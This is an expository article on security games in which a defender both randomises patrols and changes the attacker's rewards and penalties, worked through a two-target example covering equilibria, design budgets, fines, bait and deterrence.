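# Security games in which the defender also sets the attacker's payoffs

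## Security games with fixed payoffs

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender has several targets to protect, such as airport terminals, flights or stretches of forest, but too few guards to cover them all at once. The attacker picks one target to strike. He could exploit a fixed schedule, so the defender randomises it. The main problem in the field is to work out how often to guard each target when the attacker can study those odds before he moves.

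Several security agencies use solutions to these games. *Game Theory for Security* (Tambe, Jain and colleagues) describes ARMOR, which began placing road checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007, and IRIS, which has scheduled US air marshals on international flights since October 2009. Both systems treat the value of an attack to each side as a fixed input, and IRIS has a tool for setting the reward values of flights. Most research also treats payoffs as fixed, as *Designing the Game to Play* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2018) notes, although a defender can sometimes change what the attacker stands to gain or lose. The effect of such a change depends on how the game with fixed payoffs works.

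### Four payoffs per target

If the attacker strikes target i when it is unguarded, the attacker gets a reward Rᵢᵃ and the defender a penalty Pᵢᵈ. If the target is guarded, the attacker gets a penalty Pᵢᵃ and the defender a reward Rᵢᵈ. Rewards are zero or more, penalties are zero or less, and the model assumes that protecting a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The game need not be zero-sum, since an attack may have propaganda value for the attacker but do the defender little harm.

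Write cᵢ for the coverage of target i, the probability that a guard protects it when the attack comes. The expected payoffs from an attack on target i are then

Uᵢᵃ = cᵢPᵢᵃ + (1 − cᵢ)Rᵢᵃ for the attacker,

Uᵢᵈ = cᵢRᵢᵈ + (1 − cᵢ)Pᵢᵈ for the defender.

With r guards, each able to protect one target at a time, the coverages can add up to at most r.

In these formulas, payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard is there, not on what the other guards are doing. This simplification makes large games tractable, and *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) bases its compact model on it. Ten guards can be assigned to 100 targets in about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways, too many for a defender to choose a probability for each. In the compact model, she chooses only 100 coverage probabilities, one for each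 target.

A game with one guard and two targets is enough to show everything that follows.

| | Attacker, no guard | Attacker, caught | Defender, no guard | Defender, attacker caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 8 | −2 | −10 | 2 |
| Target 2 | 4 | −2 | −3 | 2 |

Target 1 is more valuable to both sides. The attacker expects 8 − 10c₁ from striking it and 4 − 6c₂ from striking target 2. The defender expects −10 + 12c₁ in the first case and −3 + 5c₂ in the second.

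### Commitment and the attacker's reply

The defender moves first by committing to a set of coverages, which the attacker can observe. He learns the probability that each target is guarded, which is roughly what a few weeks of surveillance would give him, but not where the guard will be on the day of the attack. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) traces this idea to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 dissertation on two competing firms, one of which (the leader) can anticipate how the other (the follower) will respond to its output. In the standard version of that model, the leader earns an eighth more profit than it would if neither firm led, and the follower's profit drops by nearly half.

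When the defender commits first, she must know the attacker's payoffs to predict his reply, but he needs to know only her coverages, as *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) points out. Without commitment, he would have to know her payoffs too.

In the two-target example, the guard spends a share c₁ of the time at target 1 and the rest at target 2. If c₁ = 0, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender gets −10. As c₁ rises, he keeps striking target 1 and her payoff rises to −4 at an even split and −2.5 at c₁ = 0.625, where both targets are worth 1.75 to him. Beyond that point he prefers target 2, and her payoff becomes 2 − 5c₁, which falls from just below −1.125 to −3 when the guard is always at target 1. Her payoff therefore jumps at c₁ = 0.625, and her best result is at that point or just past it. She is better off there when he strikes target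 2, so heavy protection of target 1 helps her mainly by sending him to the other target.

What happens exactly at the jump is a matter of convention. The targets that give the attacker his highest expected payoff under the chosen coverage form the attack set. Here, at coverages of 0.625 and 0.375, it contains both targets. The usual solution concept, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, imposes three conditions. The attacker always strikes a target in the attack set; if the set holds several, he strikes the one that is best for the defender; and the defender, knowing this, picks the coverage that gives her the most. In the example he therefore strikes target 2, he gets 1.75 and she gets −1.125. (He could also stay at home. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, handles that option by adding a dummy target. If staying at home is worth zero to him, it does not tempt him here.)

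### Whether the tie-breaking rule is safe

An attacker has no reason to break ties in the defender's favour. The rule that he does so exists partly because the opposite rule can leave the game without a solution. If he breaks ties against her, as the weak Stackelberg equilibrium assumes, she gets −1.13 at c₁ = 0.626 and −1.1255 at c₁ = 0.6251, but −2.5 at c₁ = 0.625. She can always do better by lowering c₁ closer to 0.625 without reaching it, so she has no optimal coverage.

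The standard defence of the rule that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is that she can make him strictly prefer the target she wants with only a small loss in her own payoff. In the same example, if she moves one percentage point of guard time from target 2 to target 1, the attacker expects 1.65 from target 1 and 1.81 from target 2. He then strictly prefers target 2, and she gets −1.175 instead of −1.125.

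Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) identify a gap in that defence in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*. They observe that ties are normal in security games, since a defender who wastes no guard time tends to leave the attacker indifferent between targets. She can break a tie in her favour only if she is free to shift coverage between targets, and schedules often prevent this. For example, an air marshal who flies out must also fly back. Guo and colleagues construct a game with four targets and one guard who must follow one of four fixed schedules. In the strong equilibrium, the defender's payoff is −1/3. That payoff depends on a reply from the attacker that she cannot induce by any small adjustment to her plan, and the most she can secure near that plan is about −2/3. A quite different plan would have secured her close to −1/2. In such a game, the tie-breaking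 rule overstates her payoff and leads her to choose the wrong patrols.

Even where the nudge works, a small mistake can send the attacker to the wrong target. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader's best commitment is unique, and if it involves any randomisation it is unstable, meaning that the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader strictly worse off. In the two-target example, the other reply lowers the defender's payoff by 1.375. (Their theorem does not carry over directly to security games with more targets, whose structure forces many payoffs to be equal, so a random draw would almost never produce one.) They accept that the defender can get arbitrarily close to the promised value, but the closer she gets, the smaller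 the mistake needed to send the attacker to the wrong target. After the one-point nudge above, he prefers target 2 by only 0.16. This problem does not arise when the players' payoffs are exact opposites, because every reply that is equally good for him is then equally good for her.

In simple games where any guard can protect any target, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a reasonable benchmark for what the defender can achieve, but it is less suitable as a strategy to follow exactly.

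### One optimisation inside another

The defender's task has an unusual shape. She wants the coverage that maximises her payoff, but her payoff depends on the target struck, and that target is the answer to a maximisation of the attacker's own:

choose c and i to maximise Uᵢᵈ,

subject to 0 ≤ cⱼ ≤ 1 for every target j, c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ r,

and i maximises Uⱼᵃ over all targets j, given c.

A bilevel problem is an optimisation problem whose constraints include another player's optimisation problem. Here the defender also chooses the attacker's target i, which is another way of stating the tie-breaking rule. She may select his reply, but only from the replies that are optimal for him. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) calls this the optimistic reading of a bilevel problem and notes that it agrees with the strong Stackelberg convention.

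Bilevel problems are hard in general, even when every function in them is well behaved, and the jump in the two-target example shows one reason. A small change in the upper decision can abruptly change the lower one, so a method that starts from an even split and improves it in small steps would reach −2.5 and might never find the −1.125 on the other side of the jump. Zhu and Boedecker wrote a security game in roughly this form and used software to solve it approximately. On a randomly generated instance, the resulting coverage cut the defender's expected loss by about 80% compared with spreading the guards evenly.

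With fixed payoffs, the defender can usually do better than an approximation, because the attacker has only n possible responses and she can try them all.

### Finding the equilibrium

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the method in 2006 for games in general, and Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, rewrote it in terms of coverage. For each of the n targets, the method finds the coverage that is best for the defender if the attacker strikes that target, under the condition that striking it is a best reply for him. The defender's payoff and all the conditions are linear in the coverages, so each problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even at large sizes. The method then keeps the best of the n results for the defender.

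The example has two programs. The first maximises −10 + 12c₁ subject to 8 − 10c₁ ≥ 4 − 6c₂ and c₁ + c₂ ≤ 1. Its solution is c₁ = 0.625, and the defender gets −2.5. The second maximises −3 + 5c₂ with the first inequality reversed. Its solution is c₂ = 0.375, and the defender gets −1.125, the higher of the two payoffs. Both solutions give the same patrol and differ only in which target the attacker chooses.

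The defender still has to turn the list of coverages into guard assignments. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr show that if each guard protects one target at a time, the defender can always do this efficiently with a lottery over assignments. When a guard covers targets in pairs, as on an outward and a return flight, such a lottery may not exist. In one of their examples, with two guards and four targets, the linear program's solution covers every target all the time, although the guards can never cover more than three at once. If the guards also differ in which pairs they can take, finding the best commitment is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

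For the simple case, Kiekintveld and colleagues give a faster algorithm, ORIGAMI ("Optimizing Resources in GAmes using Maximal Indifference"), which also makes it easier to see where the answer comes from. It sorts the targets by their value to the attacker when unguarded. It then adds coverage to the most attractive target until that target is worth no more to him than the second, covers both equally attractive targets until they are worth no more than the third, and continues down the list in this way. It stops when too few guards are left to reach the next target's level, or when some target is guarded all the time and cannot be made less attractive. In the first case, it spreads the remaining coverage over the targets in the attack set so that they stay equally attractive.

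In the example, the process starts at target 1, which is worth 8 to the attacker. Each unit of coverage there lowers his expected payoff by 10, so a coverage of 0.4 brings it down to 4, the value of target 2. The defender then divides the remaining 0.6 of the guard's time so that the two targets stay equal in value. Since a unit of coverage lowers the attacker's expected payoff by 10 at target 1 and by 6 at target 2, she divides the time in proportion to 1/10 and 1/6, so 0.225 goes to target 1 and 0.375 to target 2. The totals are again 0.625 and 0.375. If the guard were on duty only 30% of the time, all of that time would go to target 1, which would still be worth 5 to the attacker, and he would strike it.

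Once the attack set is known and the guards have run out, the result fits in two formulas, which Shi and colleagues give in a slightly different form. Let Eₖ = 1/(Rₖᵃ − Pₖᵃ), and let the sums run over the attack set. The attacker's payoff M and the coverages are

M = (Σ RₖᵃEₖ − r) / Σ Eₖ,

cᵢ = Eᵢ(Rᵢᵃ − M).

In the example, M = (0.8 + 0.667 − 1)/0.267 = 1.75. The defender's own payoffs appear in neither formula. As long as she prefers a protected target to an unprotected one, the attacker's rewards and penalties alone determine where the guard stands. Her payoffs of −10 and −3 determine only which of the tied targets she would rather see attacked.

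## Deciding which payoffs can be changed and what a change costs

The defender's best coverage depends on the attacker's payoffs, so a defender who can change some of those payoffs has a second way to influence where the attacker strikes. Payoff design means choosing the attacker's rewards and penalties, either before the coverage or together with it. A model of payoff design must specify which payoffs the defender can change and what limits the changes.

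### Rewards, penalties and appearances

Each target offers two numbers to work on. The defender can lower the attacker's reward for an uncaught attack, for instance by moving valuables elsewhere. She can also raise it, which turns the target into bait: something she would rather see him attack. And she can deepen his penalty with a fine, a loss he suffers only if a guard catches him. If she changes the reward at target i by εᵢ and the penalty by δᵢ, the attacker's expected payoff there changes by

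(1 − cᵢ)εᵢ + cᵢδᵢ.

Coverage therefore determines whether a fine or an equal cut in the reward lowers the attacker's expected payoff more. In the equilibrium of the two-target example, the guard spends 62.5% of the time at target 1. A fine of 1 there lowers the attacker's expected payoff by 0.625, while cutting the reward by 1 lowers it by only 0.375. At target 2, where the guard spends 37.5% of the time, the fine lowers it by 0.375 and the reward cut by 0.625. A fine has no effect at an unguarded target.

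Shi and colleagues point out that a wildlife agency may fine a poacher more if it catches him in the core of a reserve than in the outer zone. Their example of a changed reward comes from computer networks, where an administrator can alter the value of a node (one machine on the network) to an intruder. She can change its actual value, say by moving customer records off it, or only its apparent value, by making it look more or less important than it is. Both kinds of change affect the attacker's decision in the same way, because he chooses based on what he believes.

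Moving the records also reduces the defender's loss if someone breaks in, but a false appearance does not. Shi and colleagues assume that the defender's own payoffs stay fixed however she changes the attacker's. That assumption fits fines and false appearances better than it fits real transfers of value.

In their model, rewards and penalties must also keep their signs after a change, so the defender in the example could soften the penalty at target 2 by at most 2.

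The defender cannot always set payoffs separately for each target. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital chooses a single punishment rate for all violations because punishment has to follow a consistent policy. A sequel, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), also allows a different rate for each target. Other payoffs can change only in steps. For example, a ranger would fine a poacher a round amount, not a third of $100.

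### Three forms of budget

A design budget limits how much the defender may change the attacker's payoffs, or at how many targets. Shi and colleagues study three forms of this budget, each named after a norm, which is a mathematical measure of the size of a list of changes.

The L1 budget limits the total. If moving the reward at target j by one unit costs μⱼ, and moving the penalty costs θⱼ, the defender must keep

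Σ (μⱼ|εⱼ| + θⱼ|δⱼ|) ≤ B.

This form suits an organisation that makes all its changes from a single budget. A network administrator, for example, has limited staff time and hardware, and whatever she uses on one target is unavailable for the others. With unit costs and a budget of 2, the defender in the example could cut the reward at target 1 from 8 to 6, raise the reward at target 2 from 4 to 6, or make half of each change.

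A different limit applies when legislators designate parts of a reserve as core zones, where nobody may enter and the law allows much more severe punishment, because they cannot designate the whole reserve. The L0 budget represents this by limiting the number of targets whose penalty changes, regardless of the size of each change. A target with a large enough penalty needs almost no guarding. If the penalty at target 1 were −1,000, guarding it just 0.8% of the time would reduce the attacker's expected payoff there to zero.

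Shi and colleagues apply the L0 budget to penalties only. A defender who could also set one reward without limit would guard a single target nearly all the time and make it so valuable that the attacker chose it anyway, which would make the problem trivial. Their model still lets a penalty fall to minus infinity, which no court will impose, so its solution is more credible as advice on which zones to designate than as a forecast of what designation will achieve.

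The third form, L-infinity, gives each reward and each penalty its own permitted range. It applies when a higher authority sets the range and a local agency picks the figure within it, as can happen with penalties for pollution. Changing one payoff does not reduce how much the defender can change another. If each payoff can change by up to 2, the defender in the example can change all four of the attacker's payoffs by 2 at once, a total change of 8. Because she can use every range in full, this form is the easiest to compute with, and the form with a shared total is the hardest.

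The choice among these forms should depend on which institution imposes the limit. If a park agency models its legal powers as a budget, it will end up trading harsher penalties in one zone for lighter ones in another, though the law may not require that trade.

### A hard limit or a price

All three budgets are hard limits, and changes within them don't reduce the defender's utility. In audit games, by contrast, if the hospital sets the punishment rate at x, Blocki and colleagues subtract ax from its utility, whether or not it catches anyone. This term represents the harm of having a harsh regime, such as a fearful workplace. The sequel adds the expense of keeping surplus staff in case of suspensions. It also describes an extension in which the hospital loses a further a₁x only when it catches a violator, to account for the time and effort of replacing someone it has dismissed.

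The same method works for rewards. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) studies a leader who offers side payments to several independent followers. The leader maximises the value of their behaviour minus w·C(x), where C(x) is the cost of the payments x and w is its weight.

A limit and a price can lead to quite different designs. Suppose that the only lever in the two-target example is the reward at target 1, and the defender takes ε off it. She can then guard target 2 for a share 6/(16 − ε) of the time and still have the attacker strike it, which gives her

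30/(16 − ε) − 3.

The defender's payoff is −1.125 with no change and −0.5 at ε = 4, and each additional unit up to ε = 7 helps her more than the one before. With a hard budget of 4, she spends all of it. If she instead pays a price per unit, she never chooses ε = 4. She chooses ε = 7 if the price is below about 0.21 and changes nothing if it is higher. At ε = 7 the attacker's expected payoff is zero at either target, and deeper cuts no longer help her.

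Shi and colleagues prefer the hard limit because a defender can sometimes change payoffs only once and then face many attacks. Her utility in the model is the result of a single attack, so to subtract the cost of a new law from it, she would have to know how many attacks will follow and divide the cost among them. With a hard limit, she also doesn't have to state how much damage a unit of money is worth.

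However, a budget limit can hide waste, because a defender with money left will spend it for any gain, however small. Subtracting the cost makes more sense when the cost recurs along with the violations and the defender can choose how much to spend. The hospital meets both conditions, because its staff work under the punishment policy every day and it can soften the policy if morale suffers too much.

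A defender who already knows which response she wants from the attacker can look for the cheapest change in payoffs that produces it. This is inverse optimisation. It starts from a decision and finds an objective that makes that decision optimal, usually the one closest to a given starting point, whereas ordinary optimisation starts from the objective and finds the best decision. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) surveys the field and lists the design of prices and incentives among its applications.

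In the example, suppose the guard must divide the time evenly and the defender wants the attack to fall on target 2. The attacker expects 3 from target 1 and 1 from target 2, so the defender must close a gap of 2. Because each target is guarded half the time, changing any of the attacker's four payoffs by one unit in the right direction closes the gap by half a unit. The smallest total change is therefore 4. To keep the largest single change as small as possible, the defender changes all four payoffs by 1.

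### Promises and threats that nobody has to carry out

These measures base the defender's cost on the size of a change, but some changes cost nothing because the event that would trigger them never happens. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) shows this for an outsider trying to influence a game he does not control. He can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, and they trust him to keep his word. He cannot change the rules, forbid any move or make anyone pay.

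In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half of that provider's payoff. The outsider wants them to choose different providers, so he promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The table gives agent 1's payoff first, with the payoffs after the promises in brackets.

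| | Agent 2 chooses fast | Agent 2 chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses fast | 3, 3 (13, 3) | 6, 4 (6, 4) |
| Agent 1 chooses slow | 4, 6 (4, 6) | 2, 2 (2, 12) |

Agent 1 now does better on the fast provider whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and agent 2 does better on the slow one whatever agent 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). They therefore choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

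The "k" in the title is the most the outsider may actually have to pay. For a single outcome, the lowest possible k is the sum of the most each player could gain by departing from that outcome alone. An outcome is therefore free exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Separation was already an equilibrium of the original game, and the promises only ensured that the agents would reach it. Putting both agents on the fast provider would cost 2, because each could gain 1 by leaving.

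In a security game, the equivalent of an unpaid promise is a fine at a target that the attacker avoids. Under the same even split as before, he expects 3 from target 1 and 1 from target 2. To draw him to target 2 with a reward, the defender must raise his expected payoff there by 2, and he receives that increase because he attacks there. A fine of 4 at target 1, which he would pay half the time, closes the same gap, but he never pays it because he attacks target 2. With either method, her payoff from the attack itself rises from −4 to −0.5.

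The result of Monderer and Tennenholtz assumes that the outsider observes what the players do and that the players believe him. A defender should check both assumptions. She observes only the attackers she catches, so a fine deters less as coverage falls. An uncollected fine may still have a cost. In audit games, the hospital incurs the cost ax even for punishments it never imposes. A modeller should separate the cost of having a penalty available from the cost of imposing it.

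### The older theory of incentives

Control engineers had studied threats of this kind decades earlier. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, describe a leader who announces her strategy first but acts second. She commits to a rule that makes her action depend on what the follower does, rather than to a fixed action. An electricity tariff is such a rule. The company publishes the tariff, the customer decides how much electricity to use, and the bill depends on that use. They call this a reversed Stackelberg problem, and it is also known as an incentive problem.

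A small example in a survey by Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, shows how much power the rule gives her. The leader picks a number u, the follower picks a number v, and each wants to keep a cost low:

leader's cost: (v − 5)² + u²,

follower's cost: u² + v² − uv.

The leader would like u = 0 and v = 5, where her cost is 0. If she commits to u = 0, the follower picks v = 0 and her cost is 25. The best fixed number she can commit to is u = 2, which brings her cost to 20. If she instead announces the rule u = 2v − 10, the follower's cost becomes 3v² − 30v + 100, which is lowest at v = 5. He picks 5, and the rule then sets u at 0, so her cost is 0.

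Under this rule, she threatens to penalize him if he picks something else. If he picked v = 0, the rule would require her to set u = −10, which would cost him 100 and her 125. She could cut her own cost to 25 by ignoring the rule, so he may doubt that she would follow it. Ho and colleagues point out more generally that a severe penalty may also damage the leader, which may make the threat hard to believe. Several rules often lead to the same outcome, so she may be able to choose a milder one. *Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games* (2022) suggests choosing among them by how much a deviation would cost the leader and how heavily the rule would punish the followers for it.

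Payoff design in a security game is partly an incentive problem, because a schedule of fines ties the attacker's loss to the target he strikes. Patrol coverage cannot be conditional in this way, since the guard's position on the day cannot depend on where the attacker goes. The defender therefore combines an ordinary commitment, the patrol, with a conditional one, the fines, which take effect only when the patrol has placed a guard at the target attacked.

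### Why this is not standard mechanism design

Choosing the payoffs of a game before playing it resembles mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs auctions, voting rules and contracts. Shi and colleagues accept the comparison but call their setting unconventional. In most mechanism design, the main difficulty is that each participant has private information the designer needs, such as what an item is worth to him, and may lie about it.

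This difficulty arises in one of Ho and colleagues' examples, where a firm's headquarters must divide scarce resources between two divisions. Each division alone knows the facts about its own operations and could gain by misreporting them. Headquarters therefore pays a bonus that makes each division's total return rise and fall with the whole firm's payoff, so that honest reporting is also the most profitable.

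The defender in the basic security game does not need such devices, because she knows the attacker's payoffs. But she can change them only within limits, and the best patrol depends on the changes she makes. She has less control than a mechanism designer, who can write the rules from the beginning, but more than the outsider in Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, who can only offer payments.

Private information matters again when the people being inspected also file reports. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), an agent's cost depends on the type he reports and on his true type, and the inspector commits to an audit policy in advance. A tax authority is closer to this case than to the two-target example, because the people it inspects have already filed reports about themselves.

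### The option to stay away

In the two-target example with fixed payoffs, giving the attacker the option not to attack made no difference. But a defender who can change payoffs may reduce the attacker's expected payoff from an attack below zero, and a model in which he must still attack can then be wrong in either direction.

A model that gives the attacker no option to stay away can overstate the defender's payoff. Suppose that the defender cuts the attacker's reward at target 1 from 8 to zero. In the solution, the guard spends 75% of the time at target 2. The attacker strikes there despite an expected payoff of −0.5, and the defender gets 0.75. A real attacker would stay away. If the model includes that option, with a payoff of zero to both sides, the defender can get at most 1/3, by guarding target 2 just lightly enough that the attacker is still willing to strike.

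Leaving out the attacker's option to stay away can also make the defender's payoff look too low. Suppose she adds a fine of 4 at both targets. The guard can then make an attack worthless by spending at least 57.1% of the time at target 1 and 40% at target 2, which is less than 100% in total. The attacker stays away and she gets zero. A model without that option has him attack target 2 anyway and puts her payoff at −0.92, so it misses the main benefit of the fine. It would also miss a danger of using bait. If she now raised his reward at target 2 by 2, deterrence there would take 50% of the guard's time instead of 40%. One guard could no longer deter him at both targets, and he would attack again.

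Blocki and colleagues, like Xu, use a dummy target to give the attacker the option of not attacking, and they set all its costs to zero, including the punishment. In the two-target example, the defender gets 2 for catching an attacker and nothing for a day without an attack, so she would rather lure him in, for a payoff of 1/3, than deter him. Zero may be the right value for a police force trying to break up a gang, but an airport would presumably value a day without an attack more highly, which would change the best design.

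In contract theory, the same requirement is called the participation constraint. A contract must leave the other party at least as well off as he would be without it. Groot and colleagues note that this constraint does not appear directly in the usual reverse Stackelberg models. In their numerical example, the leader's rule leaves the follower with a cost of 25, which he accepts only because the model does not include an option to leave.

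## What a change in the attacker's payoffs does to the outcome

In the two-target example, the defender wants the attack to fall on target 2, where her payoff is −3 + 5c₂, so she wants to guard that target as much as she can. But if she guards it too much, the attacker switches to target 1. Changing his payoffs helps her by moving the point at which he switches.

To find that point, write R and P for the attacker's reward and penalty at a target, and D for R − P, the difference that a guard makes to him there. With one guard, c₁ = 1 − c₂. The attacker expects R₂ − D₂c₂ from target 2 and P₁ + D₁c₂ from target 1, and these are equal when

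c₂ = (R₂ − P₁) / (D₁ + D₂).

With the original payoffs, this is 6/16, or 0.375. Suppose the defender can change the attacker's payoffs by a total of 2, at no loss to herself, and the attacker must attack one of the targets.

| Change | Coverage of target 2 | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | −1.125 | 1.75 |
| Bait: reward at target 2 from 4 to 6 | 0.444 | −0.78 | 2.44 |
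| Fine: penalty at target 1 from −2 to −4 | 0.444 | −0.78 | 1.33 |
| Reward at target 1 from 8 to 6 | 0.429 | −0.86 | 1.43 |
| Penalty at target 2 from −2 to 0 | 0.429 | −0.86 | 2.29 |

A unit of bait at target 2 and a unit of fine at target 1 each add one to both the numerator and the denominator, so any split of the budget between them gives the same coverage. The other two changes only reduce the denominator. If the defender tried to have target 1 attacked instead, the best she could get with the same budget would be −1.43, which is worse than changing nothing. So she has to decide which target she wants attacked before deciding which payoffs to change.

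### The chance of being caught

Coverage explains this ranking, because a fine lowers the attacker's expected payoff in proportion to his chance of being caught, while a change in the reward affects it in proportion to his chance of escaping. Before any change, he has a 62.5% chance of being caught at target 1 and a 62.5% chance of escaping at target 2. A fine of 2 at target 1 or a bait of 2 at target 2 therefore shifts the difference between his expected payoffs at the two targets by 1.25, and each of the other two changes shifts it by 0.75.

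After the bait or the fine, target 2 is better for the attacker by 1.25, so the defender can move coverage from target 1 to target 2 until both are equally good for the attacker again. Each unit of coverage the defender moves closes the gap by D₁ + D₂, which is now 18, so she can move 1.25/18, or 0.069. After the reward cut, the gap is 0.75 and D₁ + D₂ is 14, so she can move only 0.054.

The ranking reverses once target 2 is guarded more than half the time. Shi and colleagues use the same fact in a proof, that at a target guarded half the time or less, changing the reward uses the least budget for a given change in the attacker's expected payoff. In the example, the reversal comes at a budget of 4, where every permitted mixture of the four changes brings c₂ to exactly one half. With a budget of 6, a fine at target 1 gives the defender −0.27, while cutting the reward there gives her 0.

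A defender who receives her budget in instalments could easily allocate it badly. If she puts 4 into the fine and then 2 into cutting the reward, she gets −0.22. She would do better to withdraw the fine and put all 6 into cutting the reward.

### Bait, fines and further attackers

The bait and the fine are equally good for the defender in this game, but the attacker much prefers the bait. His expected payoff is 2.44 with the bait and 1.33 with the fine, compared with 1.75 before the defender changed anything. The difference of 1.11 between the bait and the fine is the expected value of the bait, which is worth 2 units and which he takes with probability 0.556.

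This matters if the number of attackers isn't fixed. Suppose a second potential attacker must spend 2 to attack either target. This expense affects whether he attacks, but not which target he would choose. With the original payoffs he doesn't attack, and the fine gives him even less reason to. With the bait he does, and the defender loses 0.78 on average from each such attack. Even the weaker reward cut would be better for her than the bait if the bait attracted just over a tenth more attacks.

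The defender must also lose little by offering bait. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) models a leader who raises the follower's payoff for switching to a different action and lowers her own by doing so. If the extra 2 units at target 2 came out of the defender's own property, she would lose 1.11 of them on average and her payoff would be −1.89, compared with −1.125 without bait. Bait helps her only if she loses less than about 0.31 for each unit the attacker gains. A false appearance of value might meet that condition, but real goods usually won't.

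Economists who study law enforcement call steering offenders in this way marginal deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) explain in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that if expected penalties rise with the harm done, people who are going to offend anyway have a reason to choose a less harmful act, as when a kidnapper has a reason not to kill. They also point out that this can conflict with deterring people from offending at all, because a steep enough schedule may require very low penalties for lesser acts. Lowering the penalty at target 2 has this problem, since it raises the attacker's payoff from 1.75 to 2.29. Raising the penalty at target 1 avoids it, if the penalty there isn't already at its limit.

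Some evidence suggests that people respond to such schedules. In *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017) combined data on the sentences of US inmates with measures of maximum punishment and monitoring costs across states over 50 years. They found that steeper sanctions are associated with less severe crimes, as the theory predicts. But their sample contains only people in prison, so it is better evidence of which crimes offenders chose than of how many people the sanctions kept from offending.

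### The budget measured in guards

The defender could also improve her position by hiring. With r guards in total, where r can be a fraction, the attacker is indifferent between the targets when

c₂ = (R₂ − R₁ + rD₁) / (D₁ + D₂).

With the original payoffs, each additional guard raises c₂ by 10/16, so the defender would need 1.11 guards to raise it from 0.375 to 0.444. A budget of 2 is therefore worth about 0.11 of an extra guard if she spends it on bait or on the fine, and about 0.09 if she spends it on either of the other two changes. As a rough guide, if changing the payoffs costs more than 11% of a guard's wages, she should hire more guard time instead.

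For both players, the fine has the same effect as the extra guard time. In each case, target 2's coverage is 0.444 and the attacker's expected payoff is 1.33. The bait gives the defender the same result but leaves the attacker better off.

Bait and fine tie only when there is exactly one guard, because the chance of catching the attacker at target 1 then equals his chance of escaping at target 2. With more or less guard time, the two chances differ, as the defender's payoffs show.

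| Guards | No change | Bait of 2 at target 2 | Fine of 2 at target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.75 | −1.33 | −1.44 |
| 1 | −1.125 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| 1.2 | −0.50 | −0.22 | −0.11 |

As the defender adds guards, a fine becomes more useful because she catches more attackers, while bait becomes less useful because fewer attackers escape with it. An agency that is short of guards therefore gets more from bait, as long as the bait doesn't attract new attackers.

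The coverage c of a target in the attack set is (R − M)/D, where M is the attacker's payoff. A larger penalty raises D, so the defender needs less coverage there to hold the attacker to the same payoff and can use the freed time elsewhere. A small fine at a target she doesn't want attacked is therefore worth c/D guards per unit, and a small cut in the reward there is worth (1 − c)/D. At target 1, these values are 0.0625 and 0.0375. Both expressions hold for any number of targets, provided that the attacker is indifferent between that target and the one he strikes. They are approximate for larger changes. For example, the fine of 2 is worth 0.11 of a guard, while the formula gives 0.125.

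### Very large fines

A fine larger than 2 helps the defender more. When the fine at target 1 is f, the coverage of target 2 is (6 + f)/(16 + f), which approaches 1 as f grows. The defender's payoff then approaches 2, the payoff from catching the attacker every time. With a fine of 100, the defender's payoff is 1.57.

But the attacker's payoff in that case is −1.48, which he accepts in the model because he must attack something and target 1 is even worse. If he can stay away for a payoff of zero, he attacks target 2 only if R₂ − D₂c₂ is at least zero, so coverage of target 2 can't exceed R₂/D₂, which is 2/3. The defender reaches this limit when the penalty at target 1 is 16 (a fine of 14 on top of the original 2), and her payoff is then 1/3. Raising the penalty further only saves guard time. At a penalty of 72, she needs the guard at target 1 only 10% of the time and has 23% left over. Spending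 that time at target 2 would reduce her payoff from 1/3 to zero, because the attacker would stay away.

The ceiling depends only on the payoffs at the target the defender wants attacked, so she can raise it with bait there but not with fines elsewhere or extra guards. With a reward of 6 at target 2 and a large enough fine at target 1, the ceiling rises to 3/4 and her payoff to 0.75.

The defender can reach the original ceiling by cutting the reward at target 1 by only 7, half the size of the fine. The guard is then at target 1 only a third of the time, so an attacker there would be twice as likely to escape as to be caught. A penalty of 16 may not be enforceable, since Polinsky and Shavell limit a fine to what the offender owns. If the attacker in the example had only 10 to lose, the defender could get at most −0.08 with a fine at target 1.

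The defender might also use fines to stop the attack altogether. One guard can make both targets worthless to the attacker exactly when the product of the two penalties, taken as positive numbers, is at least the product of the two rewards, which is 32. Penalties of 16 at target 1 and 2 at target 2 just meet this condition. Setting both penalties at about 5.66 meets it with the smallest total increase, 7.3.

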